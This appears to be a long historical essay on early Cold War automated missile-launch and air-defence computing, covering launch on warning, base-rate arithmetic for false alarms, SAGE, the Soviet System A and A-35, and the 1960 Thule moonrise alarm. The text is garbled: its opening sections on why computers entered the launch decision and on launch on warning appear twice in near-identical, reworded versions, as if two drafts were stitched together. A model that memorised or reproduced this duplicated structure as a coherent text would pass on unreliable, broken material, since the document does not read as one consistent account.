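# Automated missile-launch systems of the early Cold War and the limits of planning for every contingency

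## Why the superpowers wanted computers in the launch decision

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both built computers into their nuclear forces. Some watched for an enemy attack, some aimed and fired defensive missiles, and some carried launch orders to missile crews. A few designs would have taken over part of the decision to retaliate. The term "automated launch system" loosely covers any machinery that performs one or more of the steps between detecting an attack and firing a missile, so it doesn't specify which steps are automated.

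Both countries turned to computers because missiles left so little time to decide whether to launch. An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a rocket that carries nuclear warheads through space to another continent. According to Alan Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), an ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, and the American warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect it about halfway, leaving roughly 15 minutes. Satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor extend the warning to nearly 30 minutes, according to a collection of declassified records from the National Security Archive (2019), but the United States deployed them only in the early 1970s. These radars and satellites, with their computers, make up an early-warning system.

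Submarines shortened the time further. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, put the flight time of a missile from a submarine near the coast at 5 to 10 minutes to Washington and 8 to 15 minutes to the middle of the country.

Short warning mattered more because planners feared that their weapons would not survive a first strike, a surprise attack that aims to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can fire. Wohlstetter (1958) wrote the classic statement of this fear in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on the essay, said planners should count "what we would have left" after the enemy's first blow, since only that could deter anyone. As missiles became more accurate, fewer weapons could be expected to survive. Borning listed one older Soviet missile with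 a reported accuracy of 1,400 metres (the radius within which half the warheads land) and a newer one with 350 metres, accurate enough to threaten even a hardened underground silo. The Soviet Union had more to lose from a first strike because it kept a larger share of its warheads on land.

Leaders and their telephone lines were easier to destroy than missile silos. In 1981 Pentagon analysts studied an attack that opened with submarine missiles. They assumed that strikes on command posts and communications would come 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface, and concluded that "no combination of systems and procedure was fast enough" to assess the warning, decide and send the order.

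### Launch on warning and riding out the attack

One response to all this is launch on warning: firing in retaliation on sensor evidence, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The attacker's warheads then land on empty silos. The alternative is riding out the attack, which means absorbing the blow, confirming that it happened, and retaliating with whatever survived. (A related phrase, "launch under attack", causes endless confusion. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it exactly like launch on warning, while other writers keep it for a launch on stronger evidence.)

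Launch on warning was attractive partly because it was cheaper than the alternatives. OTA estimated that dependable sensors and communications would cost billions of dollars, while other ways of protecting the planned MX missile would cost tens of billions. Launch on warning might also deter an attack without being used. Harold Brown, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, argued in 1970 that merely having the capability would make a Soviet strike on American silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition.

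The main objection is that nobody can call a missile back. Bombers can take off on a doubtful warning and turn around, as *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) notes. For this reason, planners on Eisenhower's National Security Council doubted in 1960 that policy would ever allow missiles to be launched on the basis of a warning system alone. In November 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, assured a senator that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning, convene the president and his advisers, send the order and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. (Burr doubts that the missiles of the day could have launched that quickly.) Yet a witness remembered McNamara furiously telling an Air Force general that the country would never launch on warning while he held the job, even if that meant buying 10,000 missiles.

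Other critics worried about the person who would have to decide. A 1978 Pentagon study granted that a president could choose to retaliate within a few minutes, but held that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." The strategist Herman Kahn, in a passage of *On Thermonuclear War* reproduced by the Hudson Institute, warned against relying solely on quick reaction, because a force that looks "trigger-happy" makes the enemy nervous too. He thought the Soviets were most likely to strike if they believed an American strike was coming. I think Kahn's point is hard to refute.

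## Why the superpowers wanted computers in the launch decision

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union both built computers into their nuclear forces. Some scanned for an enemy attack, some aimed and fired defensive missiles, and some carried launch orders to missile crews. A few designs would have automated part of the decision to retaliate. "Automated launch system" is a loose term for any machinery that performs one or more of the steps between detecting an attack and firing a missile, so a useful description of such a system specifies which steps it performs.

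Both countries turned to computers because missiles left so little time to respond. An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a rocket that carries nuclear warheads through space to another continent. According to the computer scientist Alan Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), an ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, and American radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect it about halfway, leaving roughly 15 minutes. Satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor increase the warning time to nearly 30 minutes, according to a collection of declassified records from the National Security Archive (2019), but the United States deployed them only in the early 1970s. These radars and satellites, with their computers, make up an early-warning system.

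Submarines shortened the time further. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimated that a missile launched from a submarine near the coast would reach Washington in 5 to 10 minutes and the middle of the country in 8 to 15 minutes.

Short warning mattered more because planners feared that their weapons would not survive an attack. A first strike is a surprise attack that aims to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can fire, and Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) is the classic statement of this fear. According to a commentary on the essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also titled *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, planners should count "what we would have left" after the enemy's first blow, since only that could deter an attack. As missiles became more accurate over the years, fewer weapons could be expected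 to survive. Borning listed one older Soviet missile with a reported accuracy of 1,400 metres (the radius within which half the warheads land) and a newer one with 350, close enough to threaten even a hardened underground silo. The danger was greater for the Soviet Union, because it kept a larger share of its nuclear weapons on land-based missiles.

Leaders and their communications were easier to destroy than missile silos. In 1981 Pentagon analysts studied an attack that began with missiles launched from submarines. They assumed that command posts would be hit 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface, and concluded that "no combination of systems and procedure was fast enough" to assess the warning, decide and send the order.

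### Launch on warning and riding out the attack

One response is launch on warning: firing in retaliation on sensor evidence, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The attacker's warheads then land on empty silos. The alternative is riding out the attack, which means absorbing the blow, confirming that it happened, and retaliating with whatever survived. (A related phrase, "launch under attack", causes a good deal of confusion. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it just like launch on warning, while some writers keep it for a launch on stronger evidence.)

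Launch on warning was cheaper than other ways of protecting the planned MX missile. OTA estimated that dependable sensors and communications would cost billions of dollars, while the alternatives would cost tens of billions. The capability alone might also deter an attack. Harold Brown, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, argued in 1970 that it would make a Soviet strike on American silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition.

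The main objection to launching on warning is that missiles cannot be recalled. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) notes that bombers, by contrast, can take off on a doubtful warning and turn around. In 1960, planners on Eisenhower's National Security Council doubted that policy would ever allow missiles to be launched on a warning system's signal alone. In November 1961, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, assured a senator that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning, convene the president and his advisers, send the order, and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. Burr wonders whether the cumbersome missiles of the day could have been launched that quickly. Yet a witness remembered a furious McNamara telling an Air Force general that the country would never launch on warning while he held the job, even if that required 10,000 missiles.

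Other critics worried about the person who would have to decide. A 1978 Pentagon study acknowledged that a president could choose to retaliate within a few minutes, but held that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." In *On Thermonuclear War*, the strategist Herman Kahn warned that a force that looks "trigger-happy" makes the enemy nervous, and that the Soviets were most likely to strike if they thought an American strike was coming. Being able to launch quickly can therefore protect the missiles but also make a Soviet attack more likely.

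The United States added a launch-under-attack option to its war plan in October 1979. Documentary evidence on the Soviet side is thin, but the National Security Archive infers that Soviet officials at first thought their early-warning systems were too poor for a quick launch and found the option more plausible by the early 1980s.

### The chain from sensor to firing

An American launch in response to a Soviet one takes five steps: detection, assessment, decision, transmission of the order, and firing. Computers can do some or all of the work in each step, but how much time this saves varies greatly.

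Within seconds of a launch, a satellite detects the infrared glare of the rocket motor. Computers use the signal to count the missiles almost at once and, several minutes later, to estimate roughly where they are heading. About 15 minutes after launch, radars can show which missile fields or cities are under attack. Two US senators who investigated the warning system concluded that nobody could do this work at all without computers and fast communications (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*).

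Assessment means judging whether the report is true. In the American system that Hart and Goldwater described, officers at four command posts compared what they saw. The posts included NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack on North America, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Duty officers held a "missile display conference" about anything odd. A "threat assessment conference" brought in senior commanders, and a "missile attack conference" brought in the president. Software could merge and cross-check the data faster than people could, and designers relied on it more as the volume of data grew, but it saved time mostly by removing minutes in which an officer might have noticed that the data made no sense.

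The next step is the launch decision, for which OTA estimated there would be 20 minutes at best and no time at worst. A machine following a stored rule would need almost no time, so full automation would save the most time at this step.

Published figures disagree on how long transmission and firing took. Headquarters had to encode the order and send it, and crews had to decode it, check that it was genuine, and act on it. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas allowed four minutes for decoding and sending, plus 11 for the crews. The 11 minutes surprised them, but the Air Force had set the interval on purpose so that no crew would launch before all the others were ready. Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told the Archive that the analysts were wrong and that crews needed three minutes at most. Early liquid-fuelled missiles took up to 15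 minutes to get ready, about as long as the whole radar warning. The solid-fuelled Minuteman took seconds, and much of that gain came from the fuel and required no computer. In October 1962 the Air Force secretary told Kennedy that a group of twenty could be launched in thirty seconds.

The research institute RAND estimated in a 1975 study that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. With 15 minutes of radar warning, that would leave eight minutes for both assessment and decision; satellite warning would leave about 23. On the McDonnell Douglas figures, radar warning alone would leave no time for either.

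### How much to hand over

Warning of an attack, transmitting or carrying out an order, and deciding whether to launch are three different functions for a machine, but writers have often confused them. *Launch On Warning*, an article in the activist magazine *Science for the People*, described a launch-on-warning system as one that would leave the decision "entirely to machines", and then added that the usual version gave the president a yes-or-no choice. A president with that choice still makes the decision, even with very little time.

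OTA set out the range for a hypothetical future system, taking care to recommend none of it:

- The president hears the warning and decides on the spot.
- The president chooses responses to various kinds of attack in advance, and crews in airborne command posts execute them unless the president steps in to veto or change them.
- The president delegates, and the command-post crews decide for themselves.
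- Engineers build the chosen responses into the missile force, "wired into" it in OTA's phrase, so that no crew need act.

OTA considered storing the advance choices only as probabilities for each response and changing the probabilities daily, so that a spy who stole the instructions would learn little.

The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a middle course. If satellites showed evidence of a massive attack, about 50 Minuteman missiles would take off unarmed, and a coded command could arm them in flight. The plan fixed the response beforehand, so national leaders would only have to judge whether a massive attack was really under way. Borning objected that Soviet radars would detect the approaching missiles, and Soviet leaders might retaliate before anyone had armed them.

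On the public record, no country has handed the whole launch chain to a machine in peacetime. Perimeter, the Soviet system for getting launch orders out after a strike on the leadership, came closest of the systems known today. The American evidence is fairly direct. Hart and Goldwater found that trained people judged the data at every step and that only those people could order any action. The Soviet evidence is weaker because so much of it remains secret.

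### False alarms and missed attacks

Any warning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. A more sensitive detector misses fewer missiles but gives more false alarms from sunlight, fires and stray signals. The US Office of Technology Assessment described a similar tradeoff in launch systems, where efforts to prevent a mistaken launch will, beyond some point, increase the chance of failing to launch under a real attack.

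The Americans tended to prefer sensitive warning systems, which led to frequent conferences. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences at the command posts between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 over detections that might have threatened North America. Four cases went on to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

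What should an officer believe when the alarm sounds? Some invented numbers help. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that the detector catches 99.9% of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Now run it for a million days. Ten of them bring an attack, and the detector catches practically all ten. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms. So of roughly 1,010 alarms, ten are real, and an alarm means an attack only about 1% of the time:

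$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.00001 \times 0.999}{0.00001 \times 0.999 + 0.99999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.01$$

The 99.9% figure accurately measures how often the alarm sounds when there is an attack. But because attacks are so rare, even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms.

Requiring a second sensor to confirm an alarm can make false alarms much rarer. Suppose a radar with the same invented error rates must agree with the satellite before anyone believes the alarm. If their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm on about one day in a million, and a joint alarm is real about 91% of the time. However, the pair misses 0.2% of attacks instead of 0.1%. The United States did rely on two kinds of sensor, one detecting heat and the other tracking objects, and Garwin's plan would have given that up. But the sensors' errors may not be independent. The McDonnell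 Douglas analysts called the chance of matching false alarms "infinitesimal", while later analysts were less sure. For instance, a fault in a computer that handles data from both sensors could corrupt both reports at once.

The calculation also depends on the daily chance of attack, which no sensor measures and which an officer has to guess from the political situation. If a crisis raises that chance to 1 in 1,000, half the alarms from the original single detector will be real, so the officer can no longer dismiss an alarm as he rightly would on a quiet day.

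### Specification and contingency

Engineers can at least estimate the errors described so far. Other failures come from situations that nobody considered, which can happen even with an ordinary traffic light.

A traffic light where a side road meets a main road might use a loop of wire under the asphalt to sense the metal of a waiting car. Its specification, the statement of what the system must do in each circumstance, requires roughly that the side road get a green light within a minute when the loop senses a car, and that the main road stay green otherwise. Late one night a cyclist rides up on the side road, but the bicycle has too little metal to trip the loop, so the light stays red. The controller would still pass an inspection, because it does exactly what its specification requires, and the specification doesn't mention bicycles.

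The cyclist's arrival is a contingency, a circumstance the system may meet whether or not its designers thought of it. The problem is easy to fix, for example with a push-button, but only after somebody complains. Checking the controller more carefully against the same document would never have revealed it.

Borning saw the same gap in military computing. He considered errors in the specification the most pernicious kind, because the specification connects a system to the outside world. His example was the radar in Greenland whose computers reported the rising moon as a missile attack in 1960. Ordinary operation exposed that error quickly, much as it would expose the missing bicycle. But as far as Borning could tell from public sources, neither superpower's command system had ever run during a crisis with both sides at high alert, and no one could responsibly arrange a trial.

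## Computers that aimed and fired defensive missiles, from SAGE to the Soviet A-35

Computers first became part of a firing sequence in air defence against bombers. In the early 1950s American air defence still relied on people to coordinate radar reports and direct fighters, as it had in the Second World War. *The Birth of SAGE*, the official Air Force history by Air Defense Command, opens with an "automation debate" that ran from 1951 to 1953. Critics cited wartime experience and post-war exercises to argue that a new network of 75 radar stations had changed little. They worried mostly about speed. The narrator of an Air Force film, in a talk transcribed by the Computer History Museum (2017), warned that fast bombers "could be in on us before we could determine their tracks".

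The Air Force responded with SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which divided the United States into sectors. Each sector had a direction centre, where more than a hundred officers and airmen ran the air defence with two very large computers. In 1957 the Air Force planned about thirty of these centres. It ended up with 24, plus three higher-level combat centres, according to MITRE, the engineering organisation that helped design the system.

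### From radar return to interception

*Sage* (1957), by Everett, Zraket and Benington, three of the system's engineers, describes how a centre worked. Search radars sent coded returns down telephone lines at 1,300 pulses a second. Ships and patrol aircraft reported by teletype or voice, and staff punched some of those reports onto cards. Each digital message got a time mark on arrival, because the computer might not process it for several seconds, and a bomber flying at 600 miles an hour covers about 270 metres a second.

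A single radar return gives only a position at one moment. The program put the returns from all the radars onto one map and built them into tracks, which are running estimates of each aircraft's position and velocity. If a second return comes ten seconds after the first and 2.7 kilometres away, a tracking program calculates a speed of 270 metres a second and looks for a third return another 2.7 kilometres along the same line ten seconds later. Tracking gets harder when two aircraft cross or a return goes missing, because the program can then attach the wrong return to a track.

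Operators next judged whether each track was friendly. The centre received the flight plans of expected friendly aircraft, and the computer displayed them to help with this decision. Operators also chose the weapon, using the computer's record of which missiles and fighters were ready and of the weather at the airbases. Everett and colleagues stated that people had to make the "tactical judgments", including aircraft identification and the commitment of weapons.

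Once an operator had committed a weapon, the computer predicted an interception point and sent guidance within seconds. The orders could go to fighter squadrons, the Army's Nike missile batteries or BOMARC sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Air Defense*. BOMARC was a pilotless winged interceptor that could carry a nuclear warhead. Chicago Boyz's *The Baroque Computers of the Apocalypse* describes duplicate land lines connecting each direction centre to its BOMARC sites. The missile took off vertically on a rocket and cruised on ramjets. The SAGE computer steered it by radio towards the interception point, correcting its course as the target moved. For the last few miles, the missile homed on the bomber with its own radar.

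People decided whether to fire, and the computer did most of the work before and after that decision. However, the operators based their decisions on information the program had already filtered. The computer could force urgent displays onto an operator's screen. It could also reject an operator's action, and a small second screen then showed the reason.

Each computer had almost 60,000 vacuum tubes, and if it stopped, the whole sector was without air defence, so the designers gave each centre two identical machines. The active one copied changes in the air picture to the standby several times a minute, and the standby could take over within seconds. Many small errors also corrected themselves, because the program kept recalculating from new data. The standby protected the centre against a burnt-out tube but was much less useful against a mistake in the program, since both machines ran the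 same one.

SAGE's likely performance in a real raid is harder to judge. Everett and colleagues published design figures while the Air Force was still working to make the system operational. They reported no exercise results and gave no figures for jamming, in which an attacker floods a radar with noise or false signals. SAGE checked its messages for transmission errors, but such a check can only show that a message arrived as sent, so it would not catch a correctly formed report from a jammed radar of an aircraft that doesn't exist.

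The SAGE computer executed about 75,000 instructions a second and ran every air-defence routine at least once a minute, on a fixed schedule. When there were few aircraft to track, it finished early and waited for the next cycle. The design suggests that a large enough raid would have used up this spare time, so some work would have run late or not been done. Everett and colleagues didn't say how many tracks it would have taken.

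By the time SAGE was finished, the Soviet Union had ballistic missiles, which neither BOMARC nor a fighter could stop. Decades later, the historian Paul Edwards, in a passage quoted in USENIX's *Epic Incidents of History*, called the network "obsolete before it was completed", but he also credited it with starting a wave of computerised command systems.

### What SAGE's programmers learned about change

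The most durable evidence from SAGE concerns its software. Herbert Benington, one of the three engineers mentioned above, told a Navy symposium in June 1956 how his colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wrote large control programs. When a journal reprinted the talk in 1983 as *Production of Large Computer Programs*, he added a foreword that was franker about what had gone wrong.

The SAGE team started with an experimental program of 35,000 instructions that handled only the essentials of air defence. Twenty people understood it in detail. The team then went straight to a program of more than 100,000 instructions on a new computer, and the first version was about a year late. Benington later called this jump their biggest mistake and guessed that expanding the small program step by step would have halved the cost. In 1956 he estimated that a 100,000-instruction program cost roughly $55 per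 instruction. His audience commonly aimed for less than a dollar.

Much of that money went to testing the program. Programmers tested each component alone, then tested the assembled components on simulated inputs, and only then connected real radars. They tested against the specification, and Benington wrote that a programmer had to prove "that he satisfied his specifications, not that his program will perform as coded". Programmers could find departures from the specification this way, but not circumstances that the specification left out.

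Even the narrower job had no end. In one passage Benington hoped that thorough testing of the whole program would ensure "that all contingencies are accounted for". A few pages later he doubted that anyone could ever show that such a program met its specification under all operating conditions, and he concluded that testing "will be sampling only". Some arithmetic shows why. His example program shared 1,000 kinds of information among its 80 components. If each of them could take only two values, the number of possible combinations would be

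$$2^{1000} \approx 10^{301}.$$

Many of those combinations could never occur in practice, but the rest would still be far too many to try. Benington thought even one error in 100,000 runs of the program could be intolerable.

Benington flatly rejected the promise salesmen had made to military buyers, that a computer could adapt to new doctrine without anyone having to rebuild equipment. A minor change in what the system had to do could require several hundred revisions to its documents, as well as new code, manuals and tests. He also warned that the slightest modification could pass a limited test and "still cause critical errors for other operations". His team therefore kept every successful test in repeatable form, so that they could rerun the whole set after each change.

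This discipline seems to have worked, at least for keeping to schedule. After the first version, the programmers installed dozens of major modifications at dozens of sites, and none was more than several weeks late. But by 1983 Benington had become suspicious of insisting on a complete specification before writing any code. He compared it to setting the characteristics of a rocket engine before measuring how liquid hydrogen burns.

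### System A and the interception of 4 March 1961

Soviet engineers took on a harder target, ballistic missiles. In August 1953 seven marshals asked the Communist Party's Central Committee for a defence against them, and several leading scientists thought the idea hopeless. The radar designer Alexander Mints compared it to firing a shell at a shell, according to Military Review's *System "A"*, a popular article from a military-history website. Calculations by Grigory Kisunko, a younger radar specialist, suggested it could be done. In 1956 the government put him in charge of an experimental system, System A, at a new test range near Lake Balkhash in Kazakhstan.

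The difficulty was accuracy. Kisunko's team wanted to destroy the warhead with fragments instead of a nuclear explosion, which meant guiding the interceptor to within 50 to 75 metres. That figure comes from Kisunko's deputy Nikolai Ostapenko, whom a computer historian interviewed in 2003 (Ostapenko and Malashevich, in *Ispoved Glavnogo konstruktora*, or "A Chief Designer's Confession"). A radar measures distance much better than direction. At 150 kilometres, an error of a tenth of a degree in direction puts the target about 260 metres out of place. So Kisunko used three precision radars and relied on their distances alone. If radar $i$ stands at $(x_i, y_i, z_i)$ and measures a distance $r_i$, the target at $(x, y, z)$ must satisfy

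$$(x-x_i)^2+(y-y_i)^2+(z-z_i)^2=r_i^2, \qquad i=1,2,3.$$

Each equation describes a sphere around one radar. Three spheres generally meet at two points. Because the radars are on the ground, one of those points is below the surface, so the target is at the other. The resulting error is about five metres, according to the Military Review article.

A computer called the M-40 took the first sighting from a long-range radar, calculated the target's trajectory, pointed the precision radars at the target, and guided the interceptor, a two-stage missile called the V-1000. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, the M-40 performed up to 40,000 operations a second, had a main memory of 4,096 words, and worked "in a closed loop as a control unit", meaning that it sent its results directly to the equipment and received new radar measurements directly in return.

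The trials went badly for months. On 5 November 1960 the target missile fell halfway to the range. On 24 November an interceptor passed close enough to destroy the target (21 metres, in the popular account), but its warhead failed to do so. Ostapenko counted eleven more failures after that, which he blamed on various faulty components.

One of the faults is a small example of an unforeseen contingency. A switch on the interceptor was supposed to turn on a transponder, the radio device that let the radars follow the missile. In one test the transponder came on 40 seconds into the flight, too late to help. Vitold Sloboda, a designer at the bureau that built the missile, recalled that a crust of ice had formed on the switch before launch and melted on the way up. The engineers added a second switch. They were able to find the fault because the missile had radioed back flight data and because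 they could accept losing an interceptor in a test.

On 2 March 1961 the equipment worked, but an operator's mistake sent the interceptor toward the spent body of the target rocket instead of the warhead. The team tried again two days later. Ostapenko recalled that the day started badly, with a ban on radio transmissions and then a computer failure. He did not say what caused the failure or how it was fixed, and this account relies on his recollection. Eventually the display showed that the V-1000 had launched and then that the target had been destroyed.

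The detailed timings come from Military Review's article, a weak source for exact figures. According to the article, the long-range radar detected the warhead 975 kilometres from its expected point of fall. The interceptor flew at about 1,000 metres a second and the warhead at about 2,500, and they met at a height of 25 kilometres. If they were flying head-on, they closed at 3,500 metres a second. At that speed, a timing error of a hundredth of a second in detonation would change the distance between them by 35 metres, half the permitted miss. A person takes perhaps a fifth of a second to react to a signal, and in that time the gap would shrink by 700 metres. The M-40 could perform about 400 operations in a hundredth of a second.

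Accounts of the hit differ. Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces from 1967, wrote that searchers found the warhead wrecked by a direct hit. His memoirs form the core of *Zona otvetstvennosti* ("Zone of Responsibility") (Pozdeev, 2019). In the popular account, the interceptor missed by about 32 metres, which would mean that fragments did the damage. That seems more likely, given how the weapon worked.

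Ostapenko said that System A fired at eleven more warheads after 4 March without a failure. Moiseenko, in *Vospominaniya ob istorii KB sistemnogo programmirovaniya* (a test-range engineer's memoir), also reports eleven successful interceptions, but he took the number from Kisunko's own book, so it is not independent confirmation. The achievement itself is not in serious doubt. When the American Nike-Zeus first tried to intercept an intercontinental missile, in July 1962, it came within two kilometres. Lang (2018), in *A Majestic Bullseye*, explains that the Army counted this as a success because a nuclear warhead would have destroyed the target at that distance. Nike-Zeus depended just as much on computers. A technical history, *NIKE-ZEUS SYSTEM*, describes machines that each steered up to three interceptors at three targets and timed each explosion.

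### The A-35 around Moscow

The operational system, the A-35, was meant to protect Moscow. The government ordered it in April 1958, three years before System A's success, and the Defence Ministry issued its requirements in 1959. Ostapenko described them as full of vague points and omissions, though he conceded that the job was too new for anyone in the ministry to have written them properly. The requirements called for a defence against eight American missiles, each of which would present two objects, a warhead and a rocket body.

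The designers also replaced the fragmentation warhead with a nuclear one, which could destroy its target from much further away, so one guidance radar could replace three. An early design had 32 firing complexes around the city, and the nuclear warhead helped to cut that to 16. The builders completed eight. According to Ostapenko, the final A-35 had four long-range radars, 29 computers and 64 launchers, eight at each complex.

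Votintsev called the A-35 "fully automated" and said that state trials, using one long-range radar and three firing complexes, confirmed it could destroy a missile carrying a single warhead. His description fits the engagement itself, since computers could track the target after detection, guide the interceptor and set off its warhead. But an automatic firing cycle can start with a human order, so the description does not establish who had to give permission to fire, which matters a good deal when the interceptor is nuclear.

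By the time of the trials, new American missiles carried between three and ten warheads each and could also release light and heavy decoys and radio jammers. Votintsev acknowledged that the A-35 couldn't deal with an attack by these missiles. A single missile with ten warheads would have delivered more warheads than the whole attack described in the 1959 requirements. The military accepted the system only for experimental operation and in effect sent it back to industry for redesign.

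According to Ostapenko, the people who wrote the requirements "did not foresee" multiple warheads or countermeasures. The engineers met the requirements, but these described the wrong attack. This is the same kind of fault as the traffic light that fails to detect bicycles, except that an opponent had good reason to look for the gap.

At least some Soviet engineers seem to have known of the problem, although the A-35's requirements did not account for it. Sergei Korolev, who designed Soviet ballistic missiles, had argued from the start that missile builders would have many ways around a defence. Ostapenko said that in 1961 System A tested three Soviet devices for defeating missile defences. In August 1962 the CIA's *Preliminary Comments on an Article from the TOP SECRET Version* (1962) assessed a secret Soviet article on missile defence and found no sign of an approach to decoys. The Soviets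 seemed to prefer interception above 130,000 feet, or about 40 kilometres. Air slows a light decoy more than a heavy warhead, so a defender who waits until both have entered the atmosphere can tell them apart. But waiting also brings the explosion closer to the city, which may be why the Soviets preferred to intercept higher up.

Kisunko proposed to fix the A-35 mostly by changing its tracking algorithm, with only small changes to the equipment. In June 1975 the government let the work continue but reduced the goal to intercepting one missile with a complex payload. The minister soon removed Kisunko from the project. Ostapenko blamed the delays on sabotage by officials, but he was loyal to Kisunko, so his account may be biased. More usefully, he reports that the team had designed an improved firing complex, Argun, to follow up to 100 objects at once with a new computer. The ministry cancelled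 the computer, and with the older model Argun could follow only 13.

Moiseenko recalled that the programmers had no simulators built around the system's standard computers, so they couldn't develop their programs alongside the equipment, and this slowed the whole project. Benington's group had made simulated inputs central to its method in 1956.

### Why defence came first

Speed is the obvious reason both countries automated defence before retaliation. A president deciding whether to retaliate might have minutes, but a person is too slow to control the last moments of an interception, so missile defence requires a computer.

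Defence was also easier to practise than retaliation. System A's crews could fire at real missiles, read the flight records when they missed, and try again. Retaliation cannot be rehearsed under realistic conditions, as Borning pointed out about command systems in a crisis. But practice helps only against the targets testers choose to launch, and the A-35 passed its trials against single warheads.

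A mistaken defensive launch is also likely to do less harm than a mistaken retaliatory one. A retaliatory missile fired in error destroys a foreign city and probably starts a war, while a defensive missile fired at a false track explodes in empty sky or falls back to earth, usually over the defender's own territory, and the other side may never know. This argument is fairly strong for interceptors with conventional warheads, although they could still shoot down a wrongly identified airliner. SAGE's designers left identification to people, and the risk returned decades later with the Patriot and Aegis systems.

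The argument is much weaker for a nuclear interceptor, partly because it is dangerous even before anyone fires it. In June 1960 a BOMARC caught fire in its shelter at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey. The fire destroyed the missile's nuclear warhead and contaminated the ground nearby with plutonium. Votintsev considered it "simply inadmissible" to keep A-35 interceptors, with their corrosive fuel and powerful nuclear charges, on launchers in the open, because an accident or sabotage could contaminate the densely populated country around Moscow. Not keeping interceptors ready on their launchers is safer, but it sacrifices much of the speed that justified the automation.

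A mistaken launch could also interfere with the defence itself. In 1961 and 1962 the Soviet Union set off nuclear explosions at high altitude to learn how they affected radars and communications. (Moiseenko wrote that interceptors carried some of the nuclear charges in the autumn of 1961, but he appears to be the only witness to say so.) If an interceptor launched on a false alarm exploded and blinded the radars, a city's defence could be unable to detect a real attack a few minutes later.

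The worst consequence of firing an interceptor at a false track might be confusion. Leaders who refused to launch on warning planned to wait for proof of a nuclear attack, and the clearest proof is a nuclear explosion on or above their own country. The interceptor's warhead would produce such an explosion, and officers would then have to work out, within minutes and perhaps with damaged communications, that the blast over their capital came from their own weapon.

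## The moonrise alarm and other early-warning failures, 1960–1962

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) could only warn of an attack. It had no interceptors, and people had to decide how to respond. The Air Force first proposed the system in 1955 but shelved it because of the cost, about $1.3 billion. The Air Force revived the plan within weeks of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957.

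Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified study for Air Defense Command, summarises what the Air Force asked for that November. The network was to aim for 100 per cent reliability, work in all weather, and reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. So the planners had considered natural causes of false alarms, but the Moon does not appear in Ray's summary.

### How Thule turned echoes into a threat estimate

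The first BMEWS station, near Thule in north-west Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960. Its four fixed antennas, each about 50 metres high and 120 metres wide, together covered an arc of 160 degrees over northern Europe and north-central Asia. Narrow radar beams swept from side to side every few seconds at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon, forming two thin fans.

A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. The radar measured its direction, distance and speed from the echoes. Once its motor burns out, a missile coasts under gravity, so its position and velocity at one moment determine nearly all the rest of its path. Thule's computers extended that path to the ground and predicted when the missile would land and where, to within about 500 kilometres.

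The results went to NORAD's operations centre in Colorado Springs. Its display was designed to show the estimated launch and impact areas, the minutes until the next impact, a summary of the threat and an alarm level. SAC's headquarters in Omaha had a similar display.

The Thule station was unfinished when it opened in September 1960. The original plan included three tracking radars that could lock onto a suspicious object and follow it, partly to reduce false alarms. A spending limit removed all three from the first phase of construction, and Thule had no tracker until July 1961. Its communications weren't ready either, and according to NORAD's history, fully automatic operation began only on 31 January 1961. When the Alaskan station was at the same early stage, staff read the warnings off the computer and sent them by voice or teletype, and people at NORAD entered them into the display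 by hand. Thule may have worked the same way in its first months.

### 5 October 1960

Five days after the station opened, the Moon rose in front of one of its antennas. Ray writes that this set off alarm level five at NORAD, the highest level at the time. The station reported something crossing the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, something crossing the upper one. No predictions of impact followed, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false.

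Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues agree on the main points in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a secret study that the Institute for Defense Analyses prepared for the Pentagon. They add that SAC also treated the alarm as false, but they mention echoes in only one fan.

The 20-minute gap was itself a clue that the radar had not detected a missile. The two fans are about 150 kilometres apart at a distance of 2,500 kilometres, and a missile climbing at a few kilometres a second would cover that in about a minute. Ray does not record whether anyone noticed this.

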